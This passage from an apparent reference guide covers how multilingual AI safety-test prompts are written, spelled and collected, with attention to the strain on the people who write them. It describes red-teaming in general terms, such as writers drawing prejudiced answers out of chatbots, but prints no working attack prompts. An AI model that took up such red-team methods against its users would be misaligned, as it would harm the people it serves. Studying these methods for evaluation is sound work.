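As an experiment, Tattle used the language model Llama 3.1 to generate about 100 prompts. Staff gave it instructions in English and a person translated its English output, so these prompts were converted rather than native-authored. The output included interesting ideas for characters, but staff needed significant effort to make the prompts sound like real language. A buyer who read that the prompts were "developed with experts" would need a breakdown like this one to know how many the experts wrote.

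### BanglaSafe: one writer with a news archive

One native speaker wrote 309 of the 879 prompts in BanglaSafe, released in August 2026. The writer had no group to talk to but had a large archive of real cases, including court reporting, aid groups' files, reports from Bangladesh's financial intelligence unit, and a platform covering about 9,000 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2026.

Islam and colleagues divided the harms into 17 categories and tied each to a law or another documented source:

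- **Violence:** acid and burn attacks, mob lynching, campus violence, communal violence, and banned militant groups.
- **Harm to women and children:** rape, dowry violence, child marriage, and "eve teasing", a South Asian term for sexual harassment in public.
- **Fraud and illegal trade:** forged certificates, fake doctors, mobile-money fraud, *hundi* (informal money transfers across borders), human trafficking, and drugs such as *yaba*, a pill containing methamphetamine and caffeine.
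- **Health:** food adulterated with chemicals such as formalin, and self-harm.

Each category has 44 to 58 prompts. Islam and colleagues included an act only if it was illegal under a named Bangladeshi law, or so clearly harmful that reasonable people of all political and religious views would agree. They therefore left out blasphemy, criticism of the political opposition, sex work and LGBTQ topics.

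This rule is easier to apply consistently than Tattle's "is or should be a crime" standard, and it protects the dataset from accusations of enforcing one side's politics. But it also excludes subjects that divide a community, and a minority may most need protection on those subjects. LGBTQ people are the third most common target in Tattle's hate prompts.

Of the 879 prompts, 501 (57%) refer to a specific case, such as a named person, a dated event or a known operation. Islam and colleagues call this case anchoring. The share is highest for forged certificates (91%), where a few scandals, such as a leaked civil-service exam paper, dominate the news. It is lowest for child marriage (10%), which is common but rarely produces a famous case.

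Anchoring gives a writer working alone details that would be hard to invent, and a reader can follow the stored link to check that the harm is real. But newspapers mostly cover what reaches the police or the courts, so a news archive might not include the caste practices that Tattle's experts described after long discussion. Anchored prompts can also contain real people's names, and they become outdated quickly.

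### Five ways to ask the same thing

BanglaSafe presents each harmful act in five forms, which Islam and colleagues call conditions. The table below shows the five forms, using the lost-key request from the beginning of this reference in place of a harmful one. All five versions are in English for readability, and the last column gives the median share of Latin letters in the real prompts.

| Condition | The lost-key request in that style | Prompts | Latin letters |
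|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | I've lost my key. How do I get in? | 173 | 100% |
| English from a researcher | I study housing at a university. What do tenants do when they lose a key? | 165 | 100% |
| Formal Bangla, as in a newspaper | Report on how locked-out tenants in Dhaka get home. | 174 | 2.9% |
| Banglish, to a friend | Bro, my key's gone and I'm stuck outside, what do I do? | 190 | 7.9% |
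| Official Bangla | I am an officer at the housing authority. For our file, describe what locked-out tenants do. | 177 | 18.1% |

The forms differ in grammar as well as tone. The Banglish prompts use the familiar words for "you", *tui* and *tumi*, while the official ones use the polite *apni* or don't address anyone. The purpose also changes, since the friend wants help and the newspaper version is a request for an article, so a difference in how a model responds might come from the purpose rather than the style of Bangla.

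The machine-drafted part has 114 cases, each in all five forms, for a total of 570 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 first drafted one case per category as a trial, which produced 85 prompts. After native speakers reviewed these, four copies of the model were given instructions on pronouns, politeness, verb endings and small conversational words, and drafted the other 485. Native speakers then reviewed every line.

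Each form therefore contains 114 machine-drafted prompts, and one native speaker must have written the other 110 in English, 123 in formal or official Bangla, and 76 in Banglish. Those 76 are the only code-mixed prompts in BanglaSafe composed by a native speaker.

These prompts are also hardly romanized. In at least half of the Banglish prompts, at most 7.9% of the letters are Latin, so the text is almost entirely in Bengali script. This figure excludes English words spelled in Bengali script, so it understates the mixing. The official prompts have more Latin letters than the casual ones, partly because officials use English names and technical terms.

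### Does free choice of language produce mixed prompts?

Tattle let its experts choose their language and script, but those choices are no longer visible after the translator's work. PLACES, an image-generator project, kept its prompts as the students typed them.

The students first attended online workshops about AI safety, which included an example of each type of harm. They then brainstormed prompts at campus events, drawing on local metaphors and symbols. Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye, because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Every month the research team sent supervisors examples of prompts to encourage and to avoid. The team discouraged short descriptions such as "Indian man" and requests for national flowers and flags. It asked for longer prompts drawn from the students' own lives, written in the language they preferred for conversation.

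Even so, only 20% of the prompts that Rastogi and colleagues collected for PLACES switch languages within a sentence, compared with 42.2% in the Adversarial Nibbler contest. PLACES is much larger, so it still has about 4,100 such prompts to the contest's 1,000.

The contest's incentives may be one reason for the gap. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public leaderboard and a chance to publish, which encouraged people to submit a lot. This may explain why one person supplied so much of the contest's material. If that person liked mixing languages, the 42.2% is weak evidence about the other contestants.

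The students also had reasons to write in English. The sessions and materials were in English, and so were the six published examples of prompts to encourage, apart from local names and an honorific. One is a request for a picture of "sabon gari market in kano state". A student who takes this as a model answer will probably write an English sentence with a Nigerian place name in it. The task may have mattered just as much, because people mix languages when they talk to someone, and a prompt for an image generator is more like a caption. Some PLACES prompts, such as "Diwali" or "broken mirror", are too short for any mixing.

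### Could the software have miscounted?

Both percentages come from software that Zhang, Riesa and colleagues developed at Google and described in *A Fast, Compact, Accurate Model for Language Identification of Codemixed Text* (2018). The software first estimates the language of each word from its letters and neighbouring words. It then chooses the most likely labels for the whole sentence, allowing only one language or one of 100 permitted pairs. It cannot correctly label a sentence that mixes any other pair.

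The software labelled 98.4% of words correctly in English mixed with Hindi in Devanagari, but only 87.4% when the test included romanized Hindi. At the lower rate, an eight-word sentence contains one wrong label on average, which can be enough to make an English sentence look mixed, or the reverse.

In tests on mixed and single-language text, the software detected an average of 1.27 languages per sentence, but the true average was 1.15. Since it never assigns a sentence more than two languages, it must have labelled about 27% of the sentences as mixed, although at most 15% were. If it made similar errors on PLACES, the real share of mixed prompts would be below 20%.

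There are signs of such errors in PLACES, where Greek and Russian were among the languages the software found most often. Rastogi and colleagues removed these two from one analysis as implausible but kept Japanese and Indonesian, though few students in Mangalore or Kano are likely to have written in either language.

Names are also difficult because this software has to assign every word to a language. "Yakshagana artist", one of the prompts from Karnataka, combines the name of a local form of theatre with an English noun, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is mixed. *CoLI-Machine Learning Approaches for Code-mixed Language Identification at the Word Level* (Shashirekha, Balouchzahi and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving names and places their own categories in Kannada-English text. Even so, its best system reached a macro-F1 of only 0.64 out of 1.

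Names could have inflated the contest's figure even more. According to Rastogi and colleagues, 74% of its prompts refer to something specific to a culture, often in art, compared with 58% in PLACES. The software may count foreign art terms in English sentences as code-mixing. This is a guess, but bilingual readers could easily test it by checking 200 random prompts from each collection, which would be enough to estimate the true shares of code-mixed prompts to within about seven percentage points. Until someone does this, the gap between 20% and 42.2% is poor evidence that free choice discourages mixing.

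### Asking for a mix

The available evidence suggests that the wording of the task matters a great deal. PLACES allowed writers to mix languages and got mostly English. The Aya red-teaming form called for familiar alphabets, and all the Hindi prompts were in Latin letters. BanglaSafe made Banglish a separate condition and got 190 Banglish prompts. However, none of these projects allowed some writers to mix languages and told others to do so, which would be the fairest comparison.

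Writers who are told to mix in English may put it where they never would in a real message, and a quota, such as three English words per prompt, would make this worse. Allowing mixing without requiring it avoids this problem, but writers then have to guess what the researchers want, and students are likely to guess formal English.

A better instruction might describe the situation and let the writer decide how much to mix, much as BanglaSafe specified a casual message to a friend. In Hindi-English, the instruction might read *apne dost ko WhatsApp pe batao ki ghar ki key kho gayi hai, jaise tum normally type karte ho* ("tell your friend on WhatsApp that the house key is lost, the way you normally type"). Some writers will reply entirely in Hindi. The team should keep those prompts, because bilingual people don't mix languages in every message, and a dataset in which they always do would also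 be unrealistic.

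## What does writing harmful content do to the writers, and what protects them?

To write a believable harmful prompt, a person has to imagine someone who would send it and write in that person's voice. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* that a successful red-teamer needs an "antagonistic imagination". The work is often harder on native speakers, because teams recruit them for what they know about prejudice in their own society. For example, a writer from an oppressed caste may have to compose the insults that people have used against her family.

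Content moderators, who check posts for social media companies, judge harmful material that someone else has written. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teamers, by contrast, have to take part in the harm themselves. Red-teamers play a malicious person, draw a harmful answer out of the model, record it and start again.

Many prompt writers view harmful content as well as write it. The PLACES students, for example, had to look through the images their prompts produced. Tattle's experts mostly wrote. They read some slurs and news reports, but they didn't send their prompts to a model, so any strain they felt can't have come from a chatbot's answers.

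### Writing prejudice against your own group

The best measurements of the effect on writers come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts, all in Korean, and judged 52 successful. They answered the same psychological questionnaires before and after the task.

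| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stigmatised | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

The effect size here is Cohen's d for before-and-after scores:

d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the individual changes

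A d of 1.08 means that most people changed in the same direction, but it doesn't measure how many points they changed by. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of similar people would feel more distressed after such a session.

The fall in esteem for the group is the weakest of the four results and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). If nothing had changed, at least one of the six measures would still reach significance about a quarter of the time. Participants felt less worthy as members of the group and thought other people valued it less, but their own opinion of it didn't change significantly.

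The study had no comparison group, so the scores can't separate the effect of writing prompts from the effects of reading the answers or thinking about a painful subject for 45 minutes. The interviews help a little, because two participants described reactions to the writing itself. One man, whose attacks all failed, was ashamed of having tried to make a chatbot agree that he was inferior. A woman hesitated to write prompts that invited discrimination because doing so went against her values, and she felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences as her own. A third participant was hurt by the answers, which felt to her as if "the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from what people write.

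Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that Kim and colleagues recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a project without that screening might see worse reactions.

The participants also found the work worthwhile. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short, and most were keen to take part again. Some were proud of exposing a prejudice that Koreans rarely discuss openly. A writer can be upset by the work and still want to do it, so willingness to continue is poor evidence that the work is harmless.

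### What can counselling figures show?

PLACES paid for access to a mental health counsellor at its Punjab site, and about 39% of the students there used it, or about 47 people if the percentage refers to the 120 students who submitted prompts. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the high use "underscored the importance of such support", which is reasonable, since many students evidently wanted to talk to someone and did so when it was easy.

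The 39% figure can't show how many students the work harmed. Some students may have gone to counselling out of curiosity or to talk about exams, and others may have stayed away for fear of gossip. To interpret the figure, a reader would need to know what share of students at the same university see a free counsellor when they aren't looking at disturbing images. The figure also doesn't show whether the counselling helped. Because the students had to study generated images, the result may not apply to people who only write text.

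Tattle Civic Tech's experts said that the workshops were emotionally taxing, and that the three on sex-related crimes affected them more than the three on hate. Tattle gives no percentage, saying only that "some" of the 24 experts accepted the offer of psychological support. It had good reason to be vague, because it published the experts' names, and an exact number might have led readers to guess who had accepted.

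In the Korean study, free counselling was available for a week afterwards, but nobody reported lasting distress. Kim and colleagues would have missed the five bad reactions and the rise in distress if they had counted only requests for help. They asked people to rate their distress from 0 to 100, which takes seconds. Any project could ask every writer the same question before a session, after it and a week later.

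### What happens over months and years?

No one seems to have measured the long-term effects on prompt writers, so researchers look to content moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which moderators had intrusive thoughts, insomnia, depression and anxiety. They also cite a survey of 188 moderators, in which those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. They write that "only 93.1%" of these moderators had moderate to severe distress. The "only" looks like an editing slip, so the percentage is worth checking against the survey before quoting it.

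Moderators may screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day and can't choose what comes next. Someone who writes text for a few hours a week sees far less and decides what goes into each sentence, so the danger to most prompt writers is probably lower than moderators' rates of illness would suggest.

But writing harmful content may carry a risk that reading it doesn't. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

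Prompt writers don't hurt anyone, so a closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical signs of stress, though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes it plausible that pretending to do harm is stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that it causes lasting injury.

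Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. They cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but they also note that participants in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about the work. People who agree to be interviewed about strain may have suffered more than their colleagues, and surveys may miss the people who suffered most because they had already left.

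For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee worried that he was adding to his colleagues' distress.

Another interviewee, a woman at a technology company, said that men who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left, and that managers then gave the work to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. But it shows how letting people refuse a topic can go wrong if the work then falls to whoever finds it hardest to refuse.

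### Do insults hit harder in a first language?

Bilingual people often report that emotional language feels weaker in their second language, and laboratory experiments partly support this. In these experiments, researchers measure skin conductance, which rises when strong feelings make a person sweat slightly.

Jankowiak and Korpal (2017), in *On Modality Effects in Bilingual Emotional Language Processing*, tested 27 native Polish speakers who were studying English at university. They had started learning English at school at about age nine and spoke it very well. They read and listened to sad stories in both languages, about subjects such as physical abuse and the death of a relative. Their skin reacted less to the English stories, although other Polish speakers had rated the written versions only slightly less sad in English (4.28 out of 5) than in Polish (4.5).

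Jankowiak and Korpal also describe two earlier experiments led by Harris. In the first, Turkish speakers who had learned English late reacted more strongly to emotional words and phrases in Turkish than in English. In the second, Spanish speakers who had learned English early, unlike those who had learned it late, reacted about equally in both languages to taboo words and to childhood reprimands.

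According to *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity*, the difference typically appears in people who learned their second language in a classroom, and is often absent in people who picked it up by talking to others.

Other methods give less consistent results. *Social acquisition context matters* found increased brain responses to taboo words in a native language but not in a non-native one. It also reviews memory experiments. An early one found that people recalled emotional words better only in their first language, but a later attempt to replicate this found no difference between languages.

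These experiments measured people who were reading or listening, so any conclusion about prompt writers is an inference. Skin conductance measures momentary arousal, which can come from attention as well as distress, and a strong reaction to a word isn't an injury. Still, it seems likely that a Hindi speaker who learned English at school will find hateful content, such as slurs, more upsetting to write in Hindi than in English. Translating an English prompt into Hindi wouldn't avoid this, since the translator also has to find the Hindi slur.

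Many people who write code-mixed prompts are unlike the Polish students. Someone who has argued and sworn in English since childhood may find harmful words equally upsetting in both languages. A writer who finds them less upsetting in English might use English for the worst word, which would make the prompt less realistic if real abusers use the Hindi word.

The languages in these experiments are all normally written in Latin letters, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of romanization. A Hindi insult might feel milder in Latin letters than in Devanagari, or it might feel worse to someone who has received it that way on a phone. A project could test this by asking writers to use each language and script in random order and rate their distress after each one.

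### What protections do writers get?

The three projects with the most detail about their writers' wellbeing protected them in quite different ways.

| | Tattle Civic Tech | Rastogi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Individual call about the task | Warnings at workshops and campus events | Warning in the advert and again before starting |
| Health screening | None described | None described | Excluded seven applicants |
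| Choice of topic | Vote on the second hazard | Free choice | Fixed |
| Leaving early | Paid for workshops attended | No penalty, but two sites paid per prompt | Full pay |
| Length of work | Six workshops of 60–90 minutes | 12 weeks, with advice to take breaks | One 45-minute task |
| Support | Counselling after the last workshop | Counsellor in Punjab, links to other help | Psychologist watching for distress, then a week of free counselling |

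As far as the published work shows, nobody has tested these protections separately on prompt writers. Kim and colleagues state that they did not isolate or compare the protections they used. They offered a breathing exercise after the task, but the writers filled in the second questionnaire before it, so we can't tell from the scores whether the exercise calmed anyone. The case for each protection rests on common sense and on experience in other jobs.

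A warning about "offensive content" may not be enough for informed consent if the person has never written any. A recruiter could show candidates a mild example and describe the worst topic they might be asked to write about. Consent also has to come from the writer. Rastogi and colleagues sensibly discussed the warnings with the universities and their faculty supervisors first, but a student may find it hard to refuse something a professor has approved.

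**Choice of hazard.** A group vote can leave some writers with a topic they didn't want. Tattle asked its experts to attend at least three of the six workshops, so someone who dreaded the sex-related crimes could in principle have attended only the three on hate. A right to refuse any topic without giving a reason would make that choice clearer. Screening for trauma may protect people, but it takes away their choice and can exclude survivors who know the harm best and want to contribute.

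A fixed payment for each session, owed as soon as the session begins, would make it easier for writers to leave. One Korean participant stopped ten minutes early without losing pay. Tattle's experts kept the fees for workshops they had attended but would have earned nothing for those they missed. PLACES promised students that they could drop out without consequences, but those paid per prompt lost further earnings if they stopped.

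With a time limit set in advance, writers don't have to decide when to stop. They can't always judge this themselves, since most of the Korean participants wanted more than 45 minutes. No published comparison shows whether 45 minutes is better than 30 or 90.

**Spacing.** Tattle held its first three workshops a week apart and the three on sex-related crimes within twelve days. It blames both the topic and the tighter schedule for the greater strain of the later workshops. The two schedules differed by only a few days, since three weekly workshops span 15 days. But if the weekly workshops began on 18 September, the third fell on 2 October, and the experts then had four workshops in two weeks. Because the topic and the pace changed together, nobody can say which did more harm. A longer break before the harder topic would have been a simple precaution.

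Working in groups gives writers someone to talk to, and Rastogi and colleagues advised students to talk to each other and to their supervisors. But it also exposes each writer to the harmful content the others write. A facilitator could let people write alone and share only what they want to discuss.

**Counselling in the writer's language.** Someone who writes insults in Hausa should be able to repeat them to a counsellor without translating them. The Korean study was conducted entirely in Korean. Tattle used the Alternative Story, an Indian mental health organisation. Some of its members had taken part in the workshops, so they knew what the work was like, but some experts may not have wanted to confide in a colleague's organisation. Tattle had set money aside for support from the start but didn't tell the experts about the offer until the end. For PLACES, Rastogi and colleagues list two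 guides to traumatic material, both from American organisations, and they don't say which languages the Punjab counsellor spoke.

**Excluded topics.** Tattle ruled out prompts about sexual crimes against minors and requests for images. Research that Kim and colleagues cite supports the first exclusion, because it found that moderators who review child sexual abuse material can develop trauma symptoms at levels comparable to those of emergency responders. Excluding the topic leaves a gap in the dataset. Specialists who already have training, supervision and legal cover are better placed to fill it than students or freelancers.

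Red-teaming projects usually reward a writer when the model behaves badly. Some Korean participants felt relieved when the model refused to insult them, but also disappointed because they had failed at the task. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest counting safe answers as achievements too. This would suit a test dataset, which needs prompts that good models handle well. Writers who never send their prompts to a model, like Tattle's experts, avoid this conflict.

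### Legal risk, anonymity and credit

Some prompts ask for things that are illegal to request. Tattle's experts raised the example of asking for the name of a rape victim in India. Typing such a question into a workshop document is presumably safer than sending it to a chatbot, which might reveal the name. The law differs between countries, so a project needs advice from a local lawyer before the writing starts. Published accounts cover in detail which model answers are unsafe, but contain very little about the writer's own legal position.

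Writers who test a commercial chatbot also need accounts that belong to the project. If they use a personal account, the abusive requests stay in their chat history, and the company may suspend the account. A letter explaining the work and naming someone responsible for it would help a writer whose employer, family or local police found the prompts.

Political prompts add to the writers' risk. Three of the six prompts that the PLACES team circulated as good examples name Indian prime ministers, and two of those name Narendra Modi, who was in office at the time. A student publicly linked to such a prompt could face abuse or a complaint. Rastogi and colleagues removed personal identifiers before releasing the data, and they review requests for access to the images.

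Removing names protects a writer in a large group better than one working alone. BanglaSafe, for example, had only one native author, and colleagues will know who it was. Romanized text may also identify a writer, because friends can recognise how a person spells and mixes languages in messages.

Some writers want public credit for their work. One of Tattle's experts asked for contributors to be credited, and Tattle lists its experts by name with short biographies, a few of which mention the person's caste or sexuality. Many of these experts are activists and journalists who already speak publicly under their own names, but the same listing could endanger a student in a small town.

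Secrecy causes harm of its own. Pendse and colleagues report that many content moderators sign confidentiality agreements and get little public recognition. Some came to feel that being able to do the work meant there was something wrong with them. A confidentiality agreement for prompt writers should at least allow them to talk freely to a counsellor, a doctor or a lawyer.

A project can credit people for taking part without revealing who wrote which prompt. It could keep everyone anonymous by default and ask writers at the end, when they know what they have written, whether they want to be named. Those who say no could still receive a private reference that describes the work in general terms. Starting with anonymity is safer because the project can add names to a published dataset later but can't remove them from copies that people have already downloaded.

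## How should writers spell a language that has no standard Latin spelling?

Chinese has pinyin, an official system for writing the language in Latin letters, but Hindi, Bangla and Tamil have no such system in common use. Most people work out the spelling for themselves, so friends can recognise a person's romanized messages. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) repeats an example from the comments on a blog post, where Hindi speakers spelled the word for corruption as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*, among other ways.

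In most cases, a team collecting romanized prompts shouldn't impose a standard spelling. Writers should type as they would on their phones, and the dataset should keep exactly what they typed, with any cleaned-up version stored alongside it.

### Why do people spell the same word differently?

The Latin alphabet doesn't have enough letters for these languages. Hindi has one *t* made with the tongue against the teeth, as in *tala* ("lock"), and another made with the tongue curled back, as in *tamatar* ("tomato"). Most people write both as *t*. Hindi also distinguishes short vowels from long ones, so *kam* means "less" and *kaam* means "work". Many people write *kam* for both and trust the reader to work out the meaning.

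People also tend to write what they hear. Roark and colleagues point out that one Devanagari sign for a nasal sound becomes *m* in *sampurn* ("complete") but *n* in *sanskrit*. Urdu speakers writing in Latin letters add vowels that Urdu script usually leaves out. Regional accents show up in the spelling too. Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla for *5-DIALECTS-BN*. Someone from Noakhali, in south-eastern Bangladesh, may write *aitchi* for "I have come", where standard Bangla has *esechi*.

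People also shorten words when typing on phones. The WhatsApp question about the eighth month of pregnancy, quoted earlier, has *krna* for *karna* ("to do") and *ni* for *nahi* ("not"). Autocorrect can also turn a Hindi word into an English one. Some keyboard apps convert Latin typing into the native script as the person types, so someone who types Hindi in Latin letters every day may never send a romanized message. Recruiters should ask which script candidates' sent messages appear in, as well as how they type.

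In romanized Arabic, often called Arabizi, writers use digits for some sounds that have no Latin letter. The digit 3 stands for ع, a sound made deep in the throat, and 7 stands for ح, a strong, breathy *h*. One Egyptian might write *el mofta7 da3* ("the key is lost") and another *el moftah daa3*. Spelling also varies by country. Many Moroccans know French and write *ch* for the sound that Egyptians usually write as *sh*. Software that strips numbers from text would cut *mofta7* to *mofta*, so a team working on Arabic has to check its cleaning tools before collecting prompts.

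### How much does spelling vary?

Roark and colleagues' Dakshina dataset records how native speakers of 12 South Asian languages romanize the same words. The speakers saw a word from Wikipedia in its native script and said how they would write it in Latin letters and whether they could think of any other ways. They spelled the Tamil word for "refugees", for example, as *agathigal* twice and *akathigal* once. The dataset has 30,000 words for every language except Sindhi, which has 20,000.

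The average number of spellings per word ranged from 1.7 in Sinhala and 1.8 in Hindi to 3.8 in Bengali and 4.2 in Gujarati and Urdu. These differences are hard to interpret. Everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, so it would be odd if Urdu speakers really used more than twice as many spellings. Roark and colleagues note that some annotators offered more alternatives than others. Urdu script may also have contributed, because it usually omits short vowels and readers have to guess them.

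The averages are also a poor guide to what people type most often. Dakshina counts how many times annotators suggested a spelling, which may be one they have seen but never use. The words came from an encyclopedia, where few sentences resemble a text to a friend. Still, even people thinking carefully about a single word don't agree on one spelling. A larger collection, Aksharantar, has more than 26 million pairs of native-script and romanized words in 21 Indian languages, according to *Beyond Specialization* (2025). Dakshina covers only South Asian languages, so neither figure measures how much Arabizi varies.

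### One request, 729 spellings

Small spelling differences in single words add up quickly over a sentence. The romanized request from the person locked out of the house was *meri chabi kho gayi hai aur darwaze par tala laga hai. andar kaise jaun?* Six of its words each have at least three plausible spellings.

| Word | Meaning | Plausible spellings | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *chabi* | key | chabi, chaabi, chabhi | Long vowel; some people say a breathy *bh* |
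| *gayi* | gone | gayi, gai, gyi | Dropped letters |
| *darwaze* | door | darwaze, darwaaze, darvaze | Long vowel; a sound between *v* and *w* |
| *andar* | inside | andar, ander, andr | Unclear or dropped vowel |
| *kaise* | how | kaise, kese, kse | A vowel without its own Latin letter |
| *jaun* | should I go | jaun, jaaun, jau | Long vowel; a nasal sound at the end |

If every combination is possible, the number of versions is:

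3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729

This leaves the other words in a single spelling, although many people would shorten *hai* to *h* or write *or* for *aur*. At Dakshina's average of 1.8 spellings per Hindi word, the same six words would have only about 34 versions, while six Bengali words, at an average of 3.8 spellings each, would have about 3,000.

People won't use all 729 versions equally often. Someone who doubles long vowels in *chaabi* will probably also write *darwaaze*, and someone who writes *gyi* is likely to write *andr*. Software that picks each spelling at random would therefore produce many combinations that hardly anyone would type.

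**Duplicate detection.** Datasets usually remove prompts that are almost identical. A common method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (letter changes ÷ characters in the longer text)

Jawad and colleagues treated two sentences as near-duplicates if this kind of similarity score was above 0.9. Two of the 729 versions are *meri chaabi kho gai hai aur darwaaze par tala laga hai. ander kaise jaaun?* and *meri chabhi kho gyi hai aur darvaze par tala laga hai. andr kse jau?* They differ by ten character changes, and the longer one has 74 characters, so their similarity is 0.86. A program using the 0.9 threshold would keep both as separate requests.

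But if the original *andar* ("inside") becomes *bahar* ("outside"), the person is asking how to get out of the house instead of into it. This takes three changes in 72 characters, for a similarity of 0.96, so the program would delete one of the two requests. Comparing native-script copies would avoid the first mistake, since all 729 versions have nearly the same Devanagari form, but it wouldn't avoid the second. A person still has to look at the pairs the program flags.

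Missed duplicates matter most when a team splits its prompts into training and test sets. Numbering each request makes it easy to keep all of its spellings in the same set.

A keyword filter that searches for *chabi* finds 243 of the 729 versions, and one that requires both *chabi* and *darwaze* finds 81. A team that checks its coverage of a hazard by searching for a few local terms could easily conclude that it has too few prompts when it has enough but many use other spellings. Filters also match the wrong words. The romanized Hindi words *me* ("in"), *the* ("were"), *do* ("two") and *to* ("then") are spelled the same as English words, which is one reason software has trouble measuring how mixed a sentence is.

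A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and a rare spelling usually splits into different tokens from a familiar one. A model may have seen *darwaze* thousands of times and *darvaze* rarely, and the tokens don't guarantee that it will connect the two spellings.

Romanized text doesn't necessarily take more tokens than text in the native script. Jawad and colleagues counted tokens in their Bangla sentences and found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, needed 1.25 tokens per character in Bengali script but 0.40 in Latin letters. Gemma, another open model, needed almost the same number in both scripts. So the models' trouble with romanized Bangla can't simply be due to the text taking up too many tokens.

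Jawad and colleagues argue that unusual splitting still explains part of the problem, because sentences that needed relatively many tokens in Latin letters also lost more translation quality. Their evidence comes from four models that they fine-tuned themselves. By the main translation measure, all four scored exactly 12.0 points lower on romanized text than on Bengali script, and for Qwen, Gemma and Llama the gap was also exactly 12.0 points in every dialect. Separate measurements would almost never agree so closely, so these scores need explaining before anyone relies on them.

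### Why not use a formal scheme?

Linguists and librarians long ago developed systems for spelling these languages in Latin letters, for their own purposes. ISO 15919, an international standard, adds lines and dots to Latin letters so that each letter of an Indian script has its own equivalent. ITRANS does much the same with an ordinary keyboard, using capitals or doubled letters for the extra sounds. Avro, a keyboard program for Bangla, turns Latin typing into Bengali script.

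| | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | चाबी | दरवाज़े |
| ISO 15919 | cābī | daravāzē |
| ITRANS | chAbI | daravAze |
| Informal | chabi, chaabi, chabhi | darwaze, darwaaze, darvaze |

The transliteration schemes copy the Devanagari spelling, including a vowel in the middle of *daravāzē* that Hindi speakers don't pronounce, so the text can be reliably converted back. But people rarely write spellings like *chAbI* in messages to friends, so prompts in these schemes would test how a model handles a notation that its users rarely use.

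The choice of scheme can also greatly change the result. Jawad and colleagues had three models translate Bangla into English from Bengali script and from three Latin versions. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how closely the letters and words match a human translation, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Bengali script | Avro-style | ISO 15919 | ITRANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
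| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 43.2 | 30.1 | 28.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.0 | 23.0 | 16.9 | 14.8 |

Every model did worse with every Latin version. GPT-4o-mini lost 7 points with the Avro-style spelling and almost 22 with ITRANS, so testing only ITRANS would make romanized Bangla look about three times as damaging as testing only the Avro-style spelling would. Jawad and colleagues call the Avro-style penalty the mildest, which is true of GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but Gemini did slightly better with ISO 15919.

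They also describe their measured gaps as "conservative lower bounds". That is roughly true for the three schemes they tried, but it may not be true for the spelling people use on their phones, which they didn't compare in this test. Informal Banglish might be harder for a model because it varies so much, or easier because training data presumably includes far more of it, from social media, than ITRANS.

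### Does romanizing destroy information?

According to Jawad and colleagues, models do badly mainly because romanization irreversibly destroys information. Their Avro-style spelling uses *i* for both a short and a long vowel, *u* for another such pair, *a* for two different vowels, and *n* for several nasal letters. (The Avro keyboard itself uses capitals to keep some of these letters apart.)

To test the idea, they used fixed rules to convert the Latin text back into Bengali script, and compared the result with the original by its character error rate:

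character error rate = (characters changed, missing or added) ÷ characters in the original

Converting the romanized sentences back to their original script produced a character error rate of 0.14 to 0.21, or roughly one error for every five to seven characters. Only 2–14% of the restored sentences matched the originals exactly. Models translated the restored text no better than the romanized text. Gemini scored 55.6 on the restored text and 57.8 on the romanized text.

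This shows that fixed rules can't undo the romanization, but people don't rely on fixed rules when they read. For Dakshina, Roark and colleagues had native speakers romanize 10,000 Wikipedia sentences per language. The only spelling guidance was to write as they normally would in Latin letters. Other annotators then converted the sentences back to the native script. Their average character error rate was 0.054, about one error in 19 characters, and some of those errors were a different full stop or a proper name with two accepted spellings. People recovered free spelling much better than rules recovered a fixed scheme, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the Bangla dialects are probably harder to restore than encyclopedia sentences.

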